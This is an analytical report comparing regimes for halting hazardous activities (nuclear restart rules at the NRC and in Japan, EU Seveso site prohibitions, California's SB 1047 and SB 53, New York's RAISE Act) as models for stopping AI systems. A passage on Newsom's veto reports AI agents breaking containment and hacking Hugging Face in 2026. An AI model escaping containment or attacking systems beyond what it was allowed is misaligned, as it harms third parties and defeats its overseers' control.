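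Once the plant had closed, the burden of proof moved from the NRC to FirstEnergy. Repairing the plant was not enough. FirstEnergy itself had concluded that management failures helped cause the damage, and the NRC's oversight panel asked it to assess its safety culture before restarting. The company had regularly restarted the plant with leaking valves, and had let its restart schedule limit how much acid workers could clean off the lid. For more than a decade, mostly because of cost, it had put off a modification that would have made the nozzles easier to inspect. In February 2004 the panel still doubted that the improvements in safety culture would last. It approved the restart in March 2004, on condition that FirstEnergy commission an independent assessment of its safety culture every year for five years.

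The NRC says it has since trained inspectors to recognise corrosion and leaks, and has changed its reviews to notice sooner when an owner stops putting safety first.

### Peach Bottom and San Onofre

The one shutdown order in GAO's count went to Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors. In March 1987 the NRC discovered that control room staff had been sleeping on duty. It ordered the plant shut and did not let the first reactor restart until April 1989. The evidence was unusually simple because nobody had to estimate the growth of a crack. The owner also could not make up for sleeping operators by running the reactor cooler or refuelling earlier.

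The San Onofre plant in southern California closed even though the NRC never ordered it to shut down or refused a restart. Southern California Edison had recently replaced the steam generators, which contain thousands of thin tubes carrying hot radioactive water. In January 2012 a tube leaked in one reactor, and inspections of both reactors found tubes wearing out far too fast. That March the NRC issued a confirmatory action letter under which Edison needed its permission to restart either reactor. In October Edison proposed running the less damaged reactor at 70% power for five months and then inspecting it again.

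The agency was still studying the plan in May 2013 when a panel of its licensing judges ruled that the process amounted to a change in the licence, which entitled opponents to a hearing. Edison could no longer tell when it would get an answer, and in June it retired both reactors. Like the owner of the Northern Endeavour, it gave up before the regulator reached a final decision. San Onofre also shows that an informal letter saves time only as long as nobody persuades a judge that it has the effect of a formal order.

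### Japan: a ban on moving fuel, and a refusal

After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japan created a new Nuclear Regulation Authority and required every reactor to meet new safety standards before restarting. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant by capacity, belongs to TEPCO, which also ran the Fukushima plant. Two of the plant's reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa had passed the main safety review in 2017, but the plant was still idle when the authority learned of serious security failures. An employee had entered the control room using a colleague's identity card, and intruder detection equipment had been out of order.

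In April 2021 the authority barred TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, which prevented it from starting a reactor. The ban lasted until December 2023, when the authority was satisfied with the company's improvements. It concerned whether the company could be trusted to guard the reactors, not their design, which officials had already approved. Loading fuel is a convenient step to prohibit because it is physical and inspectors can see it. Restarting an AI model involves no obvious equivalent. After the ban ended, TEPCO waited until November 2025 for the consent of the local governor, without which Japanese utilities by custom do not restart a plant.

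In November 2024 the authority refused to let Tsuruga 2 restart, its first refusal under the new standards. The reactor's owner, the Japan Atomic Power Company, had not run it since 2011. The standards forbid important reactor buildings above an active geological fault, and the company could not show that a fault near the reactor was inactive or stopped short of it. Officials had also interrupted the review after discovering that the company had rewritten geological data in its application.

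The authority did not prove that the fault was active, and it did not have to, because the company needed permission and the doubt counted against the applicant. The NRC's staff had stronger grounds for suspicion about Davis-Besse in 2001, but that reactor was already running, so the doubt counted in favour of letting it continue. The Japanese company can apply again with new evidence, but it cannot move the reactor away from the fault, so this defect is much harder to fix than a corroded walkway on an oil vessel.

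### What an idle reactor costs

Davis-Besse could generate 882 megawatts, or about 21,000 megawatt-hours a day. At an assumed wholesale price of $30 to $50 per megawatt-hour, that electricity would sell for roughly $600,000 to $1.1 million a day. Sales over the 47 days between the NRC's original deadline and the shutdown date it accepted were worth perhaps $30 million to $50 million, though an earlier shutdown would have shifted some costs rather than added to them.

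At the time, the NRC could fine a licensee up to $120,000 per violation per day, between a ninth and a fifth of what the reactor could earn in a day. In practice it fined much less. In the 2003 financial year it proposed penalties totalling $120,000, against two power plant owners that had given it incomplete or inaccurate information. Owners therefore stood to lose far more from a day's shutdown than from a day's fine.

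The outages also cost owners far more than the penalties did. The one at Davis-Besse cost FirstEnergy about $600 million in repairs and replacement electricity, or around $800,000 for each day the reactor was off. The NRC fined the company $5.45 million in 2005, then the agency's largest fine, and in 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay another $28 million to avoid prosecution by the Justice Department. Together the two payments were less than 6% of the cost of the outage. Peach Bottom's owner paid a fine of $1.25 million. At the same assumed prices, its two reactors, of about 1,000 megawatts each, would have earned more than that in a day. TEPCO has estimated that running one large reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa would improve its results by around ¥100 billion a year, or about ¥270 million a day.

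Because a shutdown is expensive, the threat of one persuaded Dominion to inspect early and FirstEnergy to give up six weeks of operation. The expense also makes officials reluctant to carry out the threat. The staff who called an immediate shutdown "punitive" were thinking about its cost. They had not found FirstEnergy guilty of anything and were not trying to punish it.

### Faster licensing since 2025

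Congress told the NRC to work faster in the ADVANCE Act of 2024. On 23 May 2025 President Trump went further with Executive Order 14300, which called for decisions on new reactors within 18 months and a wholesale revision of the agency's rules. Most of the changes that followed concern applications for new reactors, and the NRC finalised several of them in autumn 2026:

- Applicants can use test data from reactors that the energy and defence departments have already tried out. They must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).
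- Hearings on disputed applications now start as soon as the agency admits an objection, without waiting for the staff to finish their technical review. The NRC wants to complete most of them in about a year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). They had often taken several years.
- An independent committee of experts, which has advised the agency on reactor hazards since the 1950s, will concentrate on new designs and other significant safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

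The NRC has also proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, which Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, describes as possibly its most consequential in a generation. A separate proposal would drop the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" and rely on fixed thresholds. Rowe (2026), in *Nuclear regulators remove requirement to keep radiation as low as possible*, reports that the NRC maintains the public would still have reasonable assurance of adequate protection.

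Ho Nieh, who became chairman in 2026 after Trump replaced his predecessor, defends the changes. *Independence does not mean isolation* (Acharya, 2026), whose title quotes Nieh, reports that he told an energy conference in June that the agency agreed with the administration about speed but was not compromising on safety. Greg Halnon, the chairman of the expert committee, also supports the narrower role the NRC has given it. Supporters can point out that the hearing rule does not change the standards for a licence, and that a slow review is not necessarily careful.

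In July some Democrats in Congress objected to a bill that would limit the committee's independent reviews (Patteson, 2026, *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors*). In September two Democrats, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, wrote to Nieh (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They supported efficient regulation but doubted that the NRC had studied the combined effect of 27 sets of rule changes on safety and independent oversight. They asked for every formal objection by NRC staff, and for the conditions under which the agency would restore a requirement it had removed.

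None of the three autumn rules removes the need for a licence or the power to order a shutdown, and the restart chapter was still in the inspection manual in August, according to a contents list from the NRC (2026). The changes do give people outside the agency's staff fewer chances to slow an application. According to the letter, the NRC has also revised its programme for inspecting operating reactors, which is where a case for a shutdown usually begins. If political pressure made officials less willing to order one, outsiders might not find out for a long time. The NRC took a year to explain in writing why it had dropped the Davis-Besse order, even though the discovery of the hole had led people to ask.

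## How European law stops a hazardous site that needs no licence

European authorities can shut a chemical plant or fuel depot that they never licensed, whereas the NRC shuts a reactor by suspending or changing a licence it granted. The European power comes from the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), known as Seveso III after the Italian town where dioxin from a chemical plant contaminated homes and land in 1976.

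The directive applies to sites that hold more than set quantities of dangerous substances, and puts the sites that hold the most in an upper tier with stricter duties. It does not cover radiation hazards, offshore oil and gas, or military sites. In 2022 it covered 11,059 sites, about 43% of them upper-tier, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025).

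### Three documents and no approval

The operator must send the authority a notification "a reasonable period" before building or opening a site. It covers who runs the site, which substances it will hold and in what quantities, what the operator will do with them, and anything nearby that could cause an accident or make one worse.

The operator must also write and implement a major-accident prevention policy, which sets out its aims and its managers' responsibilities. Of the three documents, this one is closest to an AI developer's safety framework. The operator has to send it to the authority only if national law requires that.

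An upper-tier operator must also send the authority a safety report that demonstrates much the same things as an offshore safety case. The public can ask to see the report, although the authority may withhold confidential parts.

The directive does not require approval of any of these documents, but many countries add a permit. *Survey on Enforcement* (Domján 2021), conducted for Hungary's disaster management directorate, collected answers from 20 officials in 19 countries. Sixteen described a formal operating permit, though three of these permits contained no conditions about dangerous substances. Authorities often stop a site without using the permit. Ten respondents said the authority issues a decision prohibiting operation, and only one relied solely on suspending or revoking the permit.

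The operator must be able to prove to the authority, at any time, that it has taken all necessary measures. Formally, the burden of proof therefore stays with the operator for as long as the site is open, which is not the case at a running American reactor.

### When an authority must stop a site, and when it may

Under Article 19 of the directive, authorities "shall prohibit" the use of a site where the operator's measures for preventing and limiting major accidents are "seriously deficient". This applies to sites about to open as well as those already running, and the order can be limited to one part of a site, such as a single tank.

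The directive does not define "seriously deficient", but it requires authorities to consider any serious failure to carry out the actions listed in an inspection report. A company that ignores its inspectors therefore strengthens the case for closing its site, even if its equipment gets no worse.

Under the second part of Article 19, authorities may, but need not, prohibit use if the operator has not submitted its notification, reports or other required information on time. This gives an ordinary filing duty much more force than a fine would. The power covers only late or missing documents. If a company files a poor safety report on time, the authority has to show that the safety measures themselves are seriously deficient before it can prohibit use.

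Finally, the operator must be able to appeal. Each country chooses the body that hears appeals, and the directive does not specify whether the site stays shut during the appeal.

Much of the evidence for a prohibition comes from inspections, which authorities must carry out whether or not the operator has filed its documents. They must visit upper-tier sites at least once a year and lower-tier sites at least once every three years, unless they have set a different schedule after systematically appraising the hazards. Within four months of an inspection, the authority must tell the operator what it found and what must be done. If it found an important breach, it must inspect again within six months.

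An authority can do all of this to a company that never had to ask its permission. The law combines notification with a duty to prohibit, which shows that a regulator can have the power to stop an activity without having licensed it. The EU's AI Act similarly lets the European Commission restrict a model it never approved.

### The wait before a large site opens

Article 10 applies the same power to new upper-tier sites. Before construction or operation begins, the authority must examine the safety report, give the operator its conclusions and, where appropriate, prohibit the site from opening. The directive does not state what happens if the authority is late.

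Britain kept *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (COMAH) after leaving the EU. Under COMAH, the operator of a new upper-tier site must not start building or operating it until the authority's conclusions arrive. The authority is usually the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), acting jointly with an environmental agency. Breaking the rule can bring up to two years in prison.

A British upper-tier site therefore cannot open until the regulator has sent its conclusions, but those conclusions need not amount to the acceptance required offshore. An offshore regulator can keep a platform shut simply because it is not persuaded. Under COMAH, the site can open even if the authority sends the operator a list of criticisms, unless the authority finds a serious deficiency and serves a prohibition notice. A vague safety report might therefore lead only to a delay and a critical letter.

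Regulation 23 of COMAH keeps Article 19's distinction between when the authority must prohibit operation and when it may. The notice must give reasons and the date it takes effect. It remains in force until the authority withdraws it in writing or an appeal succeeds, so the authority largely controls when the site can restart. Appeals go to an employment tribunal, as do appeals against notices that inspectors serve on offshore platforms.

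### Odfjell: twelve years of known defects

In 2000 Odfjell, a Norwegian shipping and storage company, bought a tank terminal in the port of Rotterdam. The terminal stored chemicals and petroleum products, and its oldest tanks dated from the 1950s. The Dutch Safety Board's *Odfjell Terminals Rotterdam* (2013) found that maintenance was behind schedule when Odfjell took over and was still behind twelve years later. Between 2005 and 2011 nobody tested the systems meant to cool the tanks and put out fires. Tests in 2012 showed that the systems on most of the tanks did not work.

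The regional environmental agency (DCMR), the labour inspectorate and the regional fire and safety service supervised the site, and all three had known for years that safety was poor. They usually asked for an improvement plan and negotiated over it at length, and Odfjell then carried out some of it or none.

The Board called this "negotiated supervision". An authority that had helped to shape a plan was committed to it, so imposing a sanction was awkward. DCMR believed that a good relationship with the company would produce the best results, and for a while a fall in recorded breaches gave this some support. But inspectors mostly examined the company's management system and made only random checks of whether the paperwork matched the site. The labour inspectorate favoured stricter enforcement, but between 2009 and 2011 it followed the others and imposed no sanctions.

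Odfjell did have environmental permits, but they did not help much. DCMR had granted them on vague terms and let the company supply some of the safety information afterwards. It also accepted notifications for many site changes that legally required a new permit. Residents lost their chance to object, and DCMR lost some of its means of enforcement.

Private checks failed too. Lloyd's, which certified the terminal's environmental management, kept renewing the certificate despite the shortcomings its auditors found. Shell, the largest customer, also knew of defects but left the government to deal with them. The parent company relied on the certificate and on Dutch supervision. They did not share their findings, so none of them had the full picture.

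In the summer of 2011, about 219 tons of highly flammable butane escaped over two weeks. Odfjell did not report the leak to DCMR, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower. The authorities then began unannounced inspections, tested the firefighting equipment and imposed penalties. In March 2012 they found that Odfjell could not prove its tanks were in order. On 20 July they ordered it to close five tanks that lacked cooling and firefighting systems, and it later had to close another 50, according to Marine Link.

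They also threatened to close the whole terminal, but Odfjell shut it down first, on 27 July. The company planned to check every firefighting system before resuming operations, according to a Reuters report, *Safety Shutdown and Recovery Plan at Odfjell Terminals, Rotterdam* (2012).

Seveso III did not yet apply, because EU countries had until 2015 to put it into national law. But its 1996 predecessor already contained the duty to prohibit, which Britain had copied almost word for word into *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1999*. Officials still have some discretion, although the word "shall" seems to remove it, because they decide whether a site is seriously deficient. A sympathetic authority can put off that decision for years.

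Nobody died in an accident at the terminal between 2000 and 2012, and there was no major fire, but the authorities' cooperative approach deserves little credit for that. Without working fire systems, the butane leak could have set off a chain of burning tanks, and a whistleblower and press attention helped to change the approach. DutchNews.nl's *Dangerous chemical companies still not up to scratch on safety* (2017) says that the Board reported worthwhile improvements that year among Dutch companies that handle dangerous chemicals, but was not yet convinced that they were safe enough.

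### How often authorities prohibit

The Commission reports that between 2019 and 2022, nine of the 27 member states prohibited the operation of a total of 67 Seveso sites because of serious deficiencies. That is 0.6% of all Seveso sites over four years, or about one in 660 each year.

Most member states reported no prohibitions for 2015 to 2018, though the European Commission's text gives no total and shows the numbers only in a chart. Authorities recorded 8,207 coercive measures of all kinds, 7,609 of them in the Netherlands and Romania and about 600 in the other 26 countries. The Commission explained that authorities generally prefer warnings and cooperation.

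These figures probably understate how often the threat of prohibition stops an activity. The Dutch respondent to Domján's survey reported that authorities announce a prohibition before imposing it, and that three companies had stopped the activities themselves, so the prohibitions never took effect. When a company stops voluntarily, there is no formal order for an authority to lift, and Article 19 has no equivalent of the NRC's letters reserving its consent to a restart.

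The German respondent wrote that authorities there mostly prohibit use after an incident, and often only for the part of the plant involved. Across the EU, the accident database lists 62 major accidents for 2019 to 2022, close to the number of prohibited sites, though the sites may not be the same. If Germany, which has a third of all Seveso sites, is typical, authorities often use the power to prevent a second accident rather than the first.

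Authorities visit far more sites than they stop. On average they inspected 65% of upper-tier sites at least once a year, down from 69% in the previous period, and scheduled visits to the rest based on a hazard appraisal. Some countries blamed the pandemic for less frequent visits. The Commission reports that the share of lower-tier sites inspected every three years rose from 65% to 86%. However, its previous report listed 6,140 of 6,686 such sites (92%) as inspected that often, so the share may actually have fallen.

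The Commission regards the low number of major accidents as evidence that the Seveso directive works. It may well be right, but its report does not compare sites covered by the directive with similar sites outside it.

### What stands up in court

Fifteen of Domján's respondents had no fixed criteria for "seriously deficient" and decided case by case. Romania had just put a list of criteria into law, including missing documents, missing fire protection and failure to carry out a risk analysis. Norway's authorities share an unpublished procedure.

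Courts have tended to support prohibitions that rest on a visible danger. At a Hungarian fertiliser plant, inspectors smelled toxic hydrogen sulphide leaking from a tank and found dead birds nearby. They had the equipment shut down on the spot and prohibited its use until the fault was corrected, and a court upheld the decision. In another Hungarian case, the authority tried to close an entire plant because it was ageing badly and lacked the staff and equipment to run safely. The court annulled the closure because the authority had not proved that the plant was unsafe, even though the directive requires operators to prove that they are safe.

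The German respondent avoided relying on failings that are hard to demonstrate in court, such as a lack of competence, and preferred technical defects backed by outside experts. The Belgian respondent would consider prohibition only for very poor performers, and thought it very difficult to use without "a real, tangible safety problem, not just a paper problem".

That would be a serious obstacle for an AI authority with the same duty. Much of what it could inspect would be documents, such as safety frameworks, test results and descriptions of safeguards. It might be convinced that a developer's tests were too weak to detect a dangerous capability and still have no evidence as concrete as a leaking tank to show a judge.

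## How SB 1047 was vetoed and pre-deployment obligations were dropped

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco that would have let a court stop a dangerous AI model before it harmed anyone. Wiener revised the bill many times, but no version required developers to get a permit. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which relies on disclosure.

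### Sworn statements to a new state office

The draft of 20 March 2024 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and others that performed about as well. According to *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the draft, a developer had to decide before training whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability", such as the ability to help someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon, or do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If it could, it had to certify this before training, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

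A developer that could not rule out the danger could still train the model if it adopted safeguards, including protection against theft, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. But it had to refrain from training if an unreasonable risk remained.

The division would have reviewed developers' certificates, issued guidance and advised the state's Attorney General on possible violations. It would have had no power to reject a certificate, so a developer could have gone ahead without hearing from the state. The threat of perjury would have given signers a strong reason to be careful, but the state would probably have discovered a false certificate only after training had begun.

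The California Chamber of Commerce called the arrangement a catch-22, because a developer had to train a model before it could test what the model could do. The Chamber said this would prevent companies from training frontier models. That overstated the problem, since a developer could choose the safeguards instead. But the Chamber was right that a company cannot sensibly swear to the abilities of a model that does not exist yet.

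### The closest any draft came to a permit

In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), written for a hearing on 18 June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepted the Chamber's point and removed both the sworn determination before training and the duty not to begin risky training. It also made the rule on release stricter. Earlier drafts required developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which the committee thought might mean only that they had to try their best, so its version prohibited such a release outright.

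The committee also added a condition that, from January 2028, would have required a developer to get a certificate of compliance from an outside auditor before using a model commercially or releasing it. The Frontier Model Division would have accredited these auditors for three years at a time.

The committee said that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime", and it was technically right, because a private auditor would have issued the certificate and no official would have examined the model. For a developer that could not get a certificate, however, the effect might have been much the same as being refused a state licence. The requirement would have worked only if auditors were willing to refuse certificates, which the private certifier at the Odfjell terminal had not been.

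### The bill that reached Newsom

By late August legislators had removed the Frontier Model Division, the penalty of perjury and the auditor's certificate. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the final text, applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, and to some expensive modified versions. Before training one, a developer had to:

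- protect it against theft and misuse;
- be able to promptly shut down the training, the model and every copy or modified version under its control;
- adopt a written safety protocol, publish it with any necessary redactions, and show the Attorney General the full text on request.

The protocol had to describe when the developer would shut the model down. It also had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to check easily whether the developer had followed them. A company whose protocol said only that it would test for dangerous capabilities "as appropriate" would therefore have broken the law by adopting it.

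The bill would also have prohibited a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms were mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or crimes by the model, or something comparably grave. The ban also covered the company's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance, so a developer could not have used such a model to write its own software.

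An independent auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would also have had to sign a statement of compliance, but the first was not due to the state until 30 days after the model's first use or release, too late to influence the launch.

SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General sue over violations. The largest penalties would have applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. These penalties were capped at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

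The March and June drafts allowed court orders only where there was harm or an imminent threat. The final text listed injunctions separately, without that condition, so the Attorney General could have asked a judge to block a release because the developer had skipped its safety assessment.

Under SB 1047, the state would still have had to persuade a judge to stop a release. Doubt alone would not have been enough, as it was to keep the Tsuruga 2 reactor shut. The Attorney General would at least have had more evidence than the public, because developers would have had to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and the state could have read the unredacted audit. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, the court could have compared the developer's safety protocol with those of its competitors.

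### Supporters and opponents

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, all advocacy groups, sponsored the bill. The Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1. Supporters argued that companies should not decide alone whether a model could kill large numbers of people, because they profit from releasing it. The Assembly committee opened its analysis with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who warned that financial incentives led their employers to avoid effective oversight. The committee considered the duties modest, since developers already claimed to do most of what the bill required.

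The Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade associations opposed SB 1047. They argued that a model's size was a poor guide to its danger, so the bill would burden responsible companies and miss small, malicious models. CalChamber (2024) warned after the veto that the bill would have stifled innovation and threatened California's lead in AI. Eight of the state's members of Congress also intervened against the bill, which was unusual.

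Developers who publish their model weights cannot shut down copies on other people's computers, and they feared liability for what strangers did with them. The June amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies a developer controls, but the developer remained responsible for the risks of many modified versions. Responsibility passed to whoever modified the model only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, almost a third of the original computing threshold. The committee doubted that this rule was workable, citing OpenAI's statement that 50 to 100 training examples can begin to change a model's behaviour. Supporters could reply that a company able to foresee such changes should take them into account before it publishes the weights.

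### Newsom's reasons, two years later

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said a California-only approach might be justified, especially if Congress did nothing. His reasons for the veto concerned which models the bill covered and the evidence behind it. He did not object to the shutdown requirement or to courts' power to block a release.

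Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. As he feared, the threshold has become less useful, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below it, although these are general-purpose models from a leading developer rather than the small, specialised ones he had in mind. The bill also allowed a state agency to revise the computing threshold from 2027. SB 53, which Newsom signed, uses the same figure of 10²⁶, so his objection applies to that law too.

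Newsom also complained that the bill ignored how people would use a model, and would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This would be a good objection if the model could only answer questions about recipes, but it is weaker when the same model can also hack computers, because the developer cannot know in advance which of its abilities someone will use. The first serious incidents of 2026 did not depend on a customer choosing a high-risk use. According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, OpenAI's agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A law that applied only to high-risk deployments could easily have missed this.

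Newsom's strongest argument in 2024 was that the bill lacked an empirical basis. The Assembly committee had described its targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", and the largest models then in use had taken about a tenth of the bill's threshold to train. By September 2026 the evidence included the hacks, and Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the order revived the "kill switch" idea from the vetoed bill.

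Wiener says that Newsom should have signed the original bill. The hack supports him in one respect, because California officials said the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, whereas SB 1047 would have required developers to report some incidents in which a model acted without a user's request, and to do so within 72 hours. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, and lawyers could have argued about whether an attack on one company did so. It is also unclear whether the bill would have prevented the attack, since the safeguards it required could have failed.

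Newsom's concern about innovation is impossible to test because the bill never took effect. The companies were already promising to do much of what it required, which suggests they could have afforded to comply. The release ban might have cost them much more, but only if one of their models was dangerous enough to trigger it.

### What the governor's experts recommended

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, to lead a study of how to govern frontier AI. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), was published in June 2025 and took no position on any particular bill.

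They called their approach "trust but verify". They recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices and pre-release tests, and that outside evaluators be able to check their claims. The law should protect whistleblowers and give evaluators safe harbours, meaning protection from legal action for good-faith research. The government should collect reports of harmful incidents. Lawmakers should be able to change the thresholds that decide which companies a law covers, and to base them on something other than computing power if it stops being a useful measure.

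None of their eight principles calls for a licence, a ban on dangerous releases or an official power to stop a model. They did not rule these out, and said that incident reports might show where regulators needed new authority. Their argument for starting with information was reasonable, since a regulator who knows little about a model would struggle to judge it, but a state that only collects information cannot act on what it learns.

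They also weakened part of Newsom's case. He had asked for empirical evidence, and they argued that this should include predictions, simulations and the history of other industries as well as harms that have already happened. On that view, the lack of a disaster in 2024 was not enough reason to wait.

### What survived in SB 53

In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener drew on the experts' recommendations to expand SB 53, until then a narrower bill. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* called the result a first-in-the-nation transparency requirement. The bill kept several parts of SB 1047, including published safety protocols, incident reports, whistleblower protection and a plan for a public computing cluster.

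SB 53 no longer required developers to be able to shut their models down. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) proposed that a developer should disclose whether it could promptly shut down the copies of its models that it controlled. The committee called this "a disclosure requirement only", so a developer could have complied by publishing that it had no such ability. The final statute dropped this proposal and does not mention shutdown, though it requires a developer to describe how it responds to safety incidents.

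SB 1047 would have banned dangerous releases. The July draft instead required a developer to publish its reasons for going ahead with a release that would pose a catastrophic risk. The committee extended this duty to every release, which gave the public more information but did not restore the ban.

The committee tried to keep the outside audits. It argued that a teacher would not let students grade their own exams, and noted that New York's legislature had just passed the RAISE Act, which the committee understood to require independent audits. Critics said there were too few qualified auditors, so the committee delayed the audits until 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. Auditors would have checked whether a developer followed its own protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to judge.

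Legislators removed the audit requirement before passing the bill that September. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry. A shortage of auditors better explains delaying the requirement than dropping it, because a firm date would have given people a reason to become auditors.

| | SB 1047, March 2024 | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, July 2025 draft |
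|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Sworn safety determination, or safeguards | Safeguards, protocol and shutdown capability | Safeguards, protocol and shutdown capability | No specific duty |
| If release poses an unreasonable risk | Developer must "refrain" | Release prohibited | Release prohibited | Developer must publish its reasons |
| Outside audit | No certificate required | Certificate needed before release from 2028 | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030, later removed |
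| State approval needed | No | No | No | No |

### New York's release ban

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change in a few months. The version legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Like SB 1047, it required no permit. It gave developers 72 hours to report serious incidents and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

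Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and brought the act close to SB 53, with a focus on published frameworks and incident reports. Once the act takes effect, New York will be able to penalise a developer that fails to file a required report or lies in one.

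## What California can do under SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. If a large developer breaks one of its main duties, California's Attorney General can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not let any official reject a safety framework, demand a better one, or delay or stop a model.

### Who the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers have some duties, but the penalty clause covers only large ones. A start-up with little revenue that used investors' money to train a model above the 10²⁶ threshold could therefore fail to report an incident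 without risking SB 53's penalty.

The duties apply only to models above the computing threshold. A developer does not have to publish a release report on a model below it, and the law encourages but does not require reports of incidents involving one. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which puts them below the threshold.

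| Duty | Who has it | Deadline | What the state may do on a breach | What SB 53 does not let it do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Review yearly; publish changes within 30 days | Seek a penalty for a missing topic or a broken commitment | Reject the framework or require stricter limits |
| Publish a transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | At or before release | Seek a penalty from a large developer | Delay the release |
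| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Seek a penalty from a large developer | Order the developer to stop using the model |
| Send summaries of risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Seek a penalty | Set a minimum standard for the assessment |
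| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers | Always | Leave the employee to sue | Collect the $1 million penalty for retaliation |

### What the state receives

A framework must cover ten topics. These include the thresholds, safeguards and security that companies' own frameworks already described, as well as internal governance and the risks of using a model inside the company. An official can object if a framework skips a topic, but not because she thinks its threshold for dangerous hacking ability is too high.

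The developer can also change its framework, and has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The wording seems to allow it to drop a commitment, release a model that the commitment would have delayed, and publish the justification afterwards.

Developers can publish the transparency report at the same time as they release the model. A large developer has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent of outside involvement. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed and why, and it must keep the unredacted text for five years. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not give the Attorney General a right to that text on request, so he has to rely on his general subpoena power.

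Incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. A report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a frontier model. The office must review each report and may pass it to the governor, legislators or federal agencies, but the public cannot obtain it under the state's records law. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised totals each year.

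The summaries of risk from internal use are also confidential. According to a California Assembly analysis, this was a late change to the bill, which had earlier required developers to disclose the assessments publicly. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that under laws of this type, a company has a reason to assess less if it has to report only the assessments it carries out and no rule sets a minimum standard for them. SB 53 reduces this problem slightly by requiring developers to describe in their frameworks how they assess internal use, and then to do what they described.

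The whistleblower rules are the strongest part of SB 53 for the people they cover. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and that order stays in force during an appeal. SB 53 provides for no other injunctions.

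SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this narrow eligibility to late amendments, which also removed contractors. An engineer on a product team can still use California's general whistleblower law to report that her employer has violated SB 53, but she has much weaker protection if she reports something dangerous that breaks no law.

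### The break-in at Hugging Face

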